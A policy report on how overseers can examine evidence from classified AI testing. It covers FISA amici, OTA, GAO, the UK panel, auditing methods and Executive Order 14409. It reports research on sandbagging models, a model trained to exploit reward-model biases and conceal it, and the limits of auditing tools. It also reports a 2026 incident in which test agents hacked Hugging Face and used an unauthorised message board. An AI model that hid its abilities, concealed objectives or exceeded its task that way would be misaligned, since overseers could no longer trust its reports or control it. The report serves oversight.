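Limiting advisers to specific issues is a serious weakness. In 2008 no judge could have asked an adviser about bundled messages, because no judge knew the NSA was collecting them. An adviser can ask the court to appoint others, so a lawyer puzzled by the technology could request an engineer. The court can also bring in technical experts whenever it thinks they would help, but neither option gives an expert the right to look for problems on their own initiative.

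The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* names ten people. Six are lawyers, and four are technologists, mostly from cybersecurity and digital forensics. The first two technologists joined in October 2018, more than nine years after the order on phone records.

The advisers' influence is hard to measure. In January 2025 the court appointed one to consider a classified surveillance technique and then refused the FBI's application to use it, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). That is encouraging, but the court might have refused anyway. The questions the court has made public are mostly legal. In 2024, for example, it asked advisers whether new limits on FBI searches covered information collected under earlier approvals, according to ODNI.

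The 2024 law also entitles 12 congressional leaders to attend the court's proceedings, and each can send up to two aides instead. These aides could include technologists, although the attorney general can set the procedures for admitting them. A Justice Department memo obtained by The Record sets out who may attend and which security rules they must follow.

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that collection continues under an approval from March 2026 and that Congress is still arguing about whether to restore the law. Unless Congress does, the duty to appoint an adviser for Section 702 reviews will have little practical effect, though the court could still appoint advisers in other cases. A draft bill in the U.S.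 Congress (2026) would change how the court designates advisers and have GAO audit the procedures for choosing surveillance targets.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

From 1974 to 1995, Congress had its own research agency for science and technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, appointed its director and approved its major studies. OTA employed about 140 permanent staff in its last years and hired outside specialists for particular projects.

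Missile-defense studies by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) show that experts working for Congress can challenge the Pentagon on a classified subject. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defense against nuclear missiles, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative. OTA commissioned a paper on space-based weapons from Ashton Carter, a physicist who had access to classified studies and later became defense secretary. *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984) concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defense was too unlikely to serve as a basis for national policy.

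General James Abrahamson, who ran the program, asked OTA to withdraw the paper. OTA sent the criticisms to outside experts, who supported Carter, and let the paper stand. An aide in a single member's office would have found it much harder to resist such pressure.

In *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) examined whether the software for a missile defense system would work. Nobody could test it under the conditions of a real nuclear attack, so OTA warned of a significant chance that it would fail catastrophically the first time it was needed. OTA could reach its own conclusions, but the Pentagon still controlled how much of the evidence the public saw. Its security review delayed the public version, and some material on how an enemy might defeat the system stayed secret.

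Congress repeatedly gave the program less money than Reagan requested. OTA's work may have contributed, but members also worried about cost and arms control.

The new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, when it cost about $22 million a year. Critics said OTA duplicated other agencies' work and often finished its studies too late to influence legislation. Such delays would matter a great deal for AI, since a model could easily be replaced before an 18-month study of it was finished. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it again.

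### The Government Accountability Office

GAO took over some of this work and in 2019 created a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. GAO hires them as ordinary employees, and those who work on classified subjects need clearances. They answer to the comptroller general, whom the president appoints to a single 15-year term with the Senate's consent. Most of GAO's work is required by law or requested by committees, so an ordinary member of Congress may have to wait a long time for help.

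GAO has a broad legal right to see federal agencies' records, but it has less power over intelligence agencies and cannot sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. It also has no general right to inspect a private company's model weights.

For a 2018 report on the cybersecurity of weapons, GAO's specialists read the Defense Department's reports on attempts to hack its own weapons. They found that testers using fairly simple tools had taken control of some systems. Program officials nevertheless believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. GAO could compare those claims with the test records, and a senator would need someone to do the same in a dispute over an AI test. The public version did not identify the weapons because the details were classified.

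That report predates the new team, which has since published several studies of AI. These studies draw mainly on published research, interviews and expert meetings, so they are useful background but provide little evidence of whether GAO could audit a classified evaluation of a frontier model.

### The UK's Technology Advisory Panel

In the United Kingdom, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how intelligence agencies and police use surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the commissioner to appoint a Technology Advisory Panel. The panel advises on how new technology affects surveillance and how agencies can intrude less on people's privacy. Its members need government security vetting, but the agencies under review do not choose them.

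The panel has two powers that the American court's advisers lack. It can raise issues that nobody has asked it about, and the agencies must give its members the documents and information they need for their work. In principle, a panel member who suspected a problem like the NSA's alert list could ask to see the list.

Little public information exists about the panel, partly because much of its work is secret. Its first chair was the statistician Bernard Silverman, and one of its early projects was a 2018 conference on how to measure intrusions into privacy.

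Even with strong powers, experts may not be the first to find problems. In early 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner that it might have broken the rules on storing and deleting intercepted data. A tribunal later found that MI5 had held some data unlawfully for years. As in the American cases, the overseer learned of the problem from the agency, though this is weak evidence against the model because the panel was still new.

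### How the four arrangements compare

| Question | Surveillance court's advisers | OTA, 1974–1995 | GAO's technologists | UK panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who picks the experts? | The presiding judges | OTA's director, whom a congressional board appointed | GAO | The commissioner |
| Who clears them? | The executive branch | The executive branch, for classified work | Federal vetting, for classified work | Government vetting |
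| What can they see? | Material the court considers relevant, with national security limits | Classified studies that agencies shared | Most agency records, with weaker rights over intelligence | Whatever they need for their work |
| Can they raise new issues? | The law confines them to the court's questions | Yes, but the board approved major studies | Yes, but requests and legal mandates take priority | Yes |
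| Whom do they answer to? | The court | Congress, through the board | The comptroller general, who reports to Congress | The commissioner |
| What have they achieved? | Advised in a case where the court refused an FBI application | Challenged the Pentagon's claims about missile defense | Exposed weak cybersecurity in weapons | Advised on measuring intrusions into privacy |

The UK panel has the best legal powers, but OTA and GAO have published much better evidence of results. OTA and GAO also had enough permanent staff to build knowledge over several years, which a part-time adviser on a single case cannot easily do. For a classified AI test, it would probably be most useful to combine the UK panel's right to demand evidence with a permanent staff like GAO's.

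### Three different shortages

Overseers often say that they lack technical expertise, but this can mean several things, and the remedies differ.

Some offices have no technical expert. There is no official count of technologists in Congress, but in 2016 Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, said he had informally counted only seven people with formal technical training among about 3,500 legislative staff. TechCongress has since placed more than 100 fellows, but most stay for about a year, so the number serving at any one time is much smaller. GAO's team is larger, but it has to serve all of Congress. Offices without an expert need money to hire one and a job that a good engineer would want.

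Other offices have an expert who cannot see the evidence, such as the House aide who used to test AI models but cannot hold SCI approval. These offices need a change in the rules or a cleared specialist from elsewhere, since hiring another engineer would not help.

The third shortage is the easiest to miss because the office already has a cleared aide, but that aide does not understand the evidence. The NSA lawyer who drafted the false description in 2006 had access to the people who ran the program but did not know what the engineers meant. Technical training in a different field may not be enough either, since a specialist in digital forensics may know little about machine learning.

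An office can sometimes ease the third shortage without clearing anyone new. Before the cleared aide reads a classified AI test, an uncleared specialist can explain how such tests usually go wrong and help the aide write questions, as long as the aide reveals nothing classified. Such preparation could have helped Senator Rockefeller in 2003, but only if he had known the briefing's subject beforehand.

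## The expertise needed to judge model weights and evaluation logs

Evidence about AI is rarely as easy to check as the NSA's alert list, where someone with access could have found the problem by counting phone numbers. A file of model weights contains billions of unlabeled numbers, and an evaluation log can be too long for anyone to read in a month. Specialists can learn a lot from both, but they need different skills, equipment and permissions for each. Even good teams with extensive access can reach the wrong answer.

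### Why nobody can read the weights

Llama 3.3 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, has about 70 billion weights. Reading them nonstop at one per second would take more than 2,200 years and teach the reader almost nothing.

When a user types a question, software turns the text into lists of numbers. The model combines these with its weights through dozens of layers, producing intermediate results called activations, and then scores each word or word fragment that could come next. A single fact or habit usually depends on many weights, and each weight also contributes to many other facts and habits. Searching the file of weights for the word "sabotage" would find nothing, even if someone had trained the model to sabotage its users' work.

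Access to a model's weights is of little use to a committee unless someone can run the model for it. An expert can often do this work without holding a copy of the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a company can let outsiders study a model's activations through a controlled connection while the weights stay on its own servers, or invite them to work on site. A company that fears theft therefore has good reason to refuse a copy of the weights, but less reason to refuse tests on them. Tests still carry some risk, because deep access can help someone work out a model's design, and an evaluator could misuse a version without safeguards.

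### What a specialist can do with them

| Task | Main skill | Computing power | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirm which model it is | Software engineering | Very little | The weights file and a trustworthy record to compare it with |
| Run new tests | Test design, statistics, knowledge of the subject | Enough to run the model many times | Permission to send queries, preferably with safety filters off |
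| Examine activations | Research experience with the insides of models | Enough to run the model and store the results | Readings from one or more layers |
| Fine-tune the model | Experience of training models | Usually the most | Permission to alter a copy |

The simplest way to confirm a model's identity is to compute a hash, a short code that changes if even one number in the file changes. If the hash matches one recorded at the time of a disputed test, the reviewer has the same weights. But the custodian usually keeps that record, so the check depends on the custodian's honesty and bookkeeping. It also covers only the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that the software around a model can change its performance considerably, and that a company may alter the model between an outside test and its release.

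New tests need the least access, since the reviewer only has to send the model questions and study the answers, but they still need powerful hardware. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.3 70B fills about 140 gigabytes of memory, more than an ordinary laptop has, so reviewers have to rent data-center chips or use the custodian's. The tests also take time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new methods or repeat failed tests.

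To examine activations, a reviewer runs the model on chosen text and records the values it computes internally. One common tool is a probe, a small program that learns from examples, such as known lies and known honest answers, to recognize a pattern in the activations. A machine-learning engineer can build a probe fairly easily, but it is much harder to tell whether the probe has learned to recognize dishonesty or something else that the lies in the examples happened to share.

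Fine-tuning means training a model a little further on new examples. Reviewers use it to test whether a model can do something it has so far failed or refused to do. Training every weight takes several times as much memory as running the model, although methods that train only a small add-on need less.

Fine-tuning can correct a misleading test result but may not explain it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities during tests. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. Another team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify those two without training the models. It judged only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly classifying all three harmless models as sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, it judged two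 correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the team could not reliably tell which ones had been sandbagging. An overseer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be should therefore ask for its results after fine-tuning. Those results are much weaker evidence that the model, or the company that trained it, intended to deceive.

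The models in that exercise came from a team that was trying to win, so the result is closest to the case of a developer trying to fool its inspectors. Auditors do better when nobody has trained the model to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an AI auditing tool identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

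### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known evidence that auditors need more than chat access to a model comes from a 2025 game in which Anthropic researchers had four teams of people investigate a model with a hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the game worked and presents a copy of the model.

AI companies often train a model using a second one, called a reward model, which scores its answers. In one experiment, researchers wrote documents describing 52 supposed biases in such scores and trained a model on those documents. They then trained it to exploit the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model went on to add needless decimal places or unrequested film recommendations to its answers. Each looks like a harmless quirk, and an auditor has to work out that they have a common cause.

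*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that auditors with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while the team that could only send queries did not. This is good evidence that access can determine whether an audit succeeds, but it comes from four teams and one model with a planted fault, and it does not separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

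Later work suggests that access to the weights and to the training data both helped. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that played the same game. It succeeded in 13 percent of single attempts, and in 42 percent when the researchers ran many investigators at once and combined their findings. Tools for looking inside the model and a tool for searching the training data were both key to its success. The researchers had also used the game while developing the investigator, so these rates may overstate its ability. A custodian that gives experts the weights but withholds the training data still gives them less than the successful auditors had.

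Query-only methods can work, but they are unreliable. Two unusual ways of prompting the original model had drawn out information about the biases in 1.2 percent and 11.4 percent of samples. Sheshadri and colleagues found that both methods almost always failed on the copy. They also found a pattern of activations that appeared when the copy exploited a bias, but they did not know whether it would have led an auditing team to the answer.

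A larger experiment found less benefit from deep access. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a country or excessive deference to users. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. It found the behavior in 35.5 percent of attempts when it could only chat with the model. It did best, at 58.0 percent, with a tool that used another AI to write varied prompts and required no access to the model's internals. Tools that read or changed the activations helped with some of the easier models but did worse overall than the best query tools, and one of them cut the success rate to 22.3 percent.

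Some tools produced useful evidence, but the investigator neglected them, could not tell a real signal from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into the right theory. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models from 2025, and a stronger model or an experienced person might have done better. It also had no training data to search, which had been important in the auditing game. But an inexperienced human reviewer could easily make the same mistakes, so an office that secures access and then sends such a reviewer may gain nothing from it.

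### Where more access stops helping

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access an auditor needs. They used small neural networks as the auditors and varied access, data and computing power together across three audit tasks, running each combination 64 times. In the table, a classifier is a simple model that sorts cases into two groups.

| Audit task | Models audited | Data | What helped most | Where more access stopped helping |
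| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measure the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | More queries and a larger auditor | Almost immediately |
| Detect whether a developer has substituted the model's answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | More access | At the middle layer, though the layer nearest the input helped again |
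| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | A view of one internal layer | After the layer nearest the output, for most models |

For the first task, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor was reasonably large, while extra access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference between two groups is a property of the model's outputs, so anyone who can collect enough outputs can measure it.

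The researchers scored the other two tasks on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means that the auditor always ranks a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one. An auditor who saw only a classifier's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5 at spotting substitutions, however many queries it made. Adding the raw score behind each answer raised the result by 0.08 on average. Adding the last internal layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. The resulting average of roughly 0.69 is well short of proof, although it includes auditors with very little data. If an overseer suspects that a custodian is faking a model's answers, collecting more yes-or-no answers may not help.

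In the lie-detection task, seeing the layer nearest the output raised an auditor's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90. One with 100 transcripts and a view of one layer scored 0.92, and one with 3,000 transcripts and a view of one layer scored 0.98. Mistral's model was an exception, since deeper layers kept improving the score and extra transcripts could make up for a lack of internal access.

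These scores fell sharply on kinds of lies the auditors had not trained on. With the most data and full access, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. More access made the results worse for one kind of lie, and more transcripts often made them worse too, probably because the auditors had learned the peculiarities of their training examples. A company may truthfully report near-perfect results for a lie detector even though its test is weak evidence of how the detector will perform on real lies.

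Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights or training data, and their auditors were programs that could not change their approach halfway through, so their findings don't contradict those of the auditing game. They do show that overseers should choose what access to request based on the question they want to answer. Someone who wants to know whether a hiring model treats men and women differently should negotiate for more queries, and can probably give up the internal access that the company least wants to grant.

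### What logs can show

Unlike the weights, which show what a model might do, a log records what it did in a particular test. A complete log shows each command the model ran and what happened next, so it could settle a dispute like the one over Mythos. Charnock and colleagues add that full transcripts can help outsiders tell whether a poor score reflects a limit on the model's abilities or an inadequate test. The reader needs to understand both the testing software and the subject, because a machine-learning researcher may not recognize a successful hack and a hacker may not notice that the test gave the model a hint.

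The most detailed public example of outsiders reading evaluation logs followed a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

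The three researchers spent six days there over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a message board they were not supposed to have. The three also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI let them use its models for free for the analysis.

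OpenAI also set limits. The two sides agreed on seven questions, on matters such as the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning and how they worked together. The questions left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The researchers could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. They could ask for more data but could not retrieve it themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the engagement, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it.

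The researchers learned things from the logs that they could not have learned by testing the model alone. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the hacking test was scored. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. The researchers found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried.

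### Eight minutes per transcript

To read 1,300 transcripts in six days, three people would each have to finish about 72 a day, or one every eight minutes in a ten-hour day.

Most of these transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). One million tokens of ordinary English is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. In eight minutes, a reader would get through less than 0.3 percent of it. Even if every transcript had been only one million tokens long, one person would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

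The actual schedule was even tighter. OpenAI did not provide the largest set, 1,196 transcripts, until the third visit. Some of these transcripts had been in the earlier sets, but with two days left, three people could have spent only about three minutes on each one.

The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents and checked selected passages themselves. They used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript. The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check properly. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious change to some software without making clear that the change was deceptive. METR thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

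Another problem was that the AI reader, GPT-5.6 Sol, was the same model that ran about 5 percent of the agents involved in the incident. The researchers saw no specific case of it lying to them, but they could not rule it out. An overseer in a similar position should have a different developer's model repeat at least part of the analysis, if the custodian allows it.

Even someone who read every transcript correctly could have drawn the wrong conclusions from the first data OpenAI supplied, because it was incomplete. On the early visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To check how complete the set was, the researchers took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them, but many were missing. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and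 concluded that the set contained only about 30 percent of the activity. It then provided a larger set, which captured a little over 90 percent.

The researchers discovered only on their third visit that some of the transcripts had been altered. A log is usually the best record of a test, but a reviewer should look for an independent source to compare it with, such as the records of another computer the model contacted.

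The investigation produced much better evidence than a company briefing would have, and OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the researchers back and giving them more data. But the company chose what to share and could edit the result. METR also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of its judgment calls when drafting, though it stood by its conclusions. An overseer with legal power to demand the logs would not need to worry as much about being invited back.

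### The people a review team needs

These cases suggest that a team reviewing both weights and logs needs several kinds of expertise, though one person may have more than one:

- A machine-learning engineer to run and fine-tune the model.
- A researcher who has studied activations and knows how probes mislead people.
- A statistician to plan samples and estimate how often the team's methods raise false alarms.
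- A data engineer to search huge logs, check whether they are complete and supervise any AI readers.
- A specialist in the subject of the test, such as network security or virology.

The team also needs someone who can explain its findings to the overseer and notice when people use the same word to mean different things. At the NSA, nobody noticed this in time.

Few people have these skills. Anthropic found that auditors vary in ability and that recruiting enough experts for a statistically meaningful study was close to impossible. For classified tests, each expert would also need a clearance. An overseer can save effort by matching the team to the question. Checking for unequal treatment may need only a statistician and a large number of queries, while investigating whether a model is hiding dangerous abilities requires most of these skills.

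### What a non-specialist can ask

An overseer doesn't need to understand activations to find out whether a review was any good. These questions use ordinary language, and a competent team should be able to answer them the same way:

- Is this exactly the model that people are using, with the same tools and safeguards? If not, what changed?
- Who chose the logs you saw, and what share of the relevant activity did they contain? How do you know?
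- How much did a person read, and what read the rest? How many of the AI reader's conclusions did you check, and how many were wrong?
- Did you try your method on a model with a known fault? Did it also accuse any harmless models?
- What could the model do after you fine-tuned it for the task?
- Would your detector work on a kind of bad behavior that it has never seen?
- What did you ask for and not get, and could it have changed your answer?
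- Who could edit your report, and what did they take out?

The question about known faults may be the most useful, because it tests the reviewers as well as the model. If Taylor's team had used its first report to decide whether to approve five real models, it would have cleared one that was hiding its abilities and held up three that were harmless. An overseer who knew that record would give the report much less weight, even without understanding the probes.

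## Who may examine evidence from classified AI testing in the United States

When the government tests an AI model in secret, overseers need to find someone who is allowed to answer their questions. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created a classified testing process but left open who outside the executive branch may check its results. The White House has also kept the rules for participating companies secret.

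### What the order provides

The White House order gave officials 60 days to build the testing process and a voluntary framework for companies to submit models. The tests measure "advanced cyber capabilities", which would include finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, share the work. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The process does not cover tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

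The NSA's director makes the key decision, but the executive order's wording leaves some doubt about which one. Under one sentence, the agencies must assess models, set the threshold and share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director. Read literally, that means setting the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, took it to mean the final decision on each model, while Senator Budd's office took it to mean the decision to share assessments. If Budd's office is right, the NSA's director decides which outside researchers learn the results. The director must consult other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, but does not need their agreement.

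Under the voluntary framework, a company can ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". That is much shorter than the usual wait for a Top Secret clearance. The company and the government together choose these partners, which get the model early partly so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

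The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for AI models. The legal site Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. But Breaking Defense (2026) explained that the NSA can assess a model whether or not its developer volunteers. It could, for example, buy access to a model already on sale.

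Companies also have reason to doubt that refusing is safe. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. The department restored access for some trusted partners on June 26 and lifted the controls four days later. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the administration's approach as a de facto licensing system.

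The order does not mention Congress. Hickok noted that it requires no unclassified summary for lawmakers and gives GAO no role. It mentions outside researchers only as people with whom officials may share assessments. It creates no rights enforceable in court, so a scientist to whom officials refuse access cannot sue under it. But agencies must still follow existing law, including their duties to inform the intelligence committees, and congressional committees can still demand records.

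### Why officials classify cyber tests

The test questions could help an attacker. A test might use a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet, or imitate a real government network. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also protects the quality of the tests, because a company that knew the questions could train a model to answer them, and one that knew the threshold could try to stay just under it.

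These are good reasons to hide the questions, the threshold and the most detailed results from the public, but weaker reasons to hide them from a cleared specialist who works for a committee. They also give little reason to hide procedural matters, such as who may take part in the program or how a company can object to a decision.

Officials can sometimes publish useful findings without revealing much sensitive information. In July 2026, the Commerce Department's testing center and the UK's AI Security Institute released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. As Khanna (2026) noted in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the two agencies found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Anyone could download Kimi K3, so an attacker could have learned this by trying it.

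### Who can see the evidence

| Group | What is known | What is undisclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency testers | The NSA, the Treasury and CISA are responsible for the tests | How they divide the work and who else in government sees the logs |
| Company staff | Some have seen the framework, and officials may share assessments with developers | Which companies take part and what their uncleared engineers can learn |
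| Trusted partners | They can use some models early | Who they are, how officials choose them and whether they see any test results |
| Committee members | They need no clearance but do need a need-to-know | Which committees, if any, have received test records |
| Cleared committee aides | They can hold Top Secret clearances and SCI approval | How highly officials classify the results and whether any aide has read the logs |
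| Independent scientists | Officials may share assessments with researchers | Whether anyone has been allowed in, and how to apply |

The NSA seems to want a central role in testing. In May 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models," but did not say which companies were taking part.

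Company staff know more about the rules than most outsiders do, but they may not know more about the results. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework in late July and suggested changes. On August 4 the White House went over the finished version with industry staff, including some from the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies that weren't invited had to guess what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

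If the engineers who built a model could not see the test results, mistakes would be harder to catch, because those engineers may be the most likely to notice that the testers used the wrong settings.

It is also unclear who ends up with the logs, because the order does not settle where agencies run the model. The company could in principle record the classified questions if testers use the model on its servers, but it may never see the transcripts if they run a copy on government machines.

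#### Members of Congress and their aides

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed on September 1 in a lawsuit over the framework, alleged that Congress had not seen the program's rules. That may be too sweeping, since the nonprofit would not normally know what officials had told an intelligence committee in private. But a U.S. Senate letter (2026), sent on August 3 by Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats, gives the claim some support. The senators asked which agencies and officials were evaluating models, what standards they used and what legal authority they had. One of the five was Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. If the NSA had already explained the program fully to Congress, he would probably have been among the first to hear.

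The senators called the administration's approach to AI models "ad hoc and unpredictable". They argued that officials who use powers delegated by Congress, such as export controls, must keep Congress fully informed. They asked for a reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Cleared aides could have studied an annex, but it would not have given them the logs themselves.

Whether an aide could read the logs depends partly on how highly officials classify them, which the order does not specify. If the logs are sensitive compartmented information (SCI), as at least some of the NSA's material quite likely is, House rules would bar members' personal aides from reading them.

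A recent appointment could make access harder for House members who are not on the Intelligence Committee. In October 2026 President Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The committee must consult the Director of National Intelligence before it votes on letting a non-member read its documents. Clayton would therefore advise the committee on who may read evidence about the AI policy he coordinates for the president.

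#### Independent scientists

Gillibrand's letter also asked whether independent experts could take part in the classified tests and under what legal authority. No answer appears to be public. A clearance from other work would not be enough by itself for an expert to take part.

Becoming a trusted partner would let a scientist's organization use a model early and perhaps run its own tests, but nothing in the order entitles partners to the government's questions or logs. Scientists can also study some models through arrangements with the companies, and anyone can download open-weight models. The White House told developers in August that it would leave open-weight models out of the voluntary program, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The NSA could still test those models itself, but scientists could not compare its results with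 their own.

### The lawsuit over the framework

On August 3, 2026, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but would not reveal its contents. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's complaint. Four days later, the group requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, and it sued on September 1.

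The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Protect Democracy wants the framework's text, the terms for companies, the names of trusted partners and the legal authority for the program, but not the classified tests or the threshold. In Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group complained that nobody outside the executive branch, including technical experts, was overseeing the program. It argued in the complaint that the information could go out of date within weeks as companies released new models.

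The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, the government said it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) described the accompanying index, which includes:

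- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31
- a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority
- 28 messages, nearly all of them emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release

The government gave several reasons for withholding the framework, including national security and the confidentiality of presidential communications. It said the names of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists.

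The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because that exemption applies only to properly classified information. The official may have been wrong, or may have meant only part of the document. Officials may also have classified the document later, which the 2009 classification order allows under extra conditions. The October letter warned of "grave damage to national security", but that phrase matches the definition of neither Secret nor Top Secret, so a congressional office cannot tell from the letter what clearance an aide would need to read the seven pages.

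No court appears to have ruled on these claims. Even if Protect Democracy loses, Congress could still get the framework, because the Freedom of Information Act does not authorize agencies to withhold anything from Congress. The obstacle is political, because Gillibrand and her colleagues are in the minority and so cannot normally issue a subpoena without Republican support.

Calls for openness have come from both sides of politics. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) organized a letter from 28 groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. The groups accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions but said lawmakers writing AI legislation needed full access. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked in October how far the industry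 had influenced the framework.

### The Commerce Department's testing center

Any aide could read the report on DeepSeek from CAISI, a civilian unit, but CAISI has become a less useful source for overseers. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By May 2026 it had evaluated models before release more than 40 times, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Some of those models never reached the public. Much of this work was already private because, as the Congressional Research Service noted, the early agreements that gave the government access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did not provide for public transparency.

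In November 2026 the Associated Press published Garance Burke's investigation of the center, which appeared on ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Burke described the center as a tiny division that had lost staff, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

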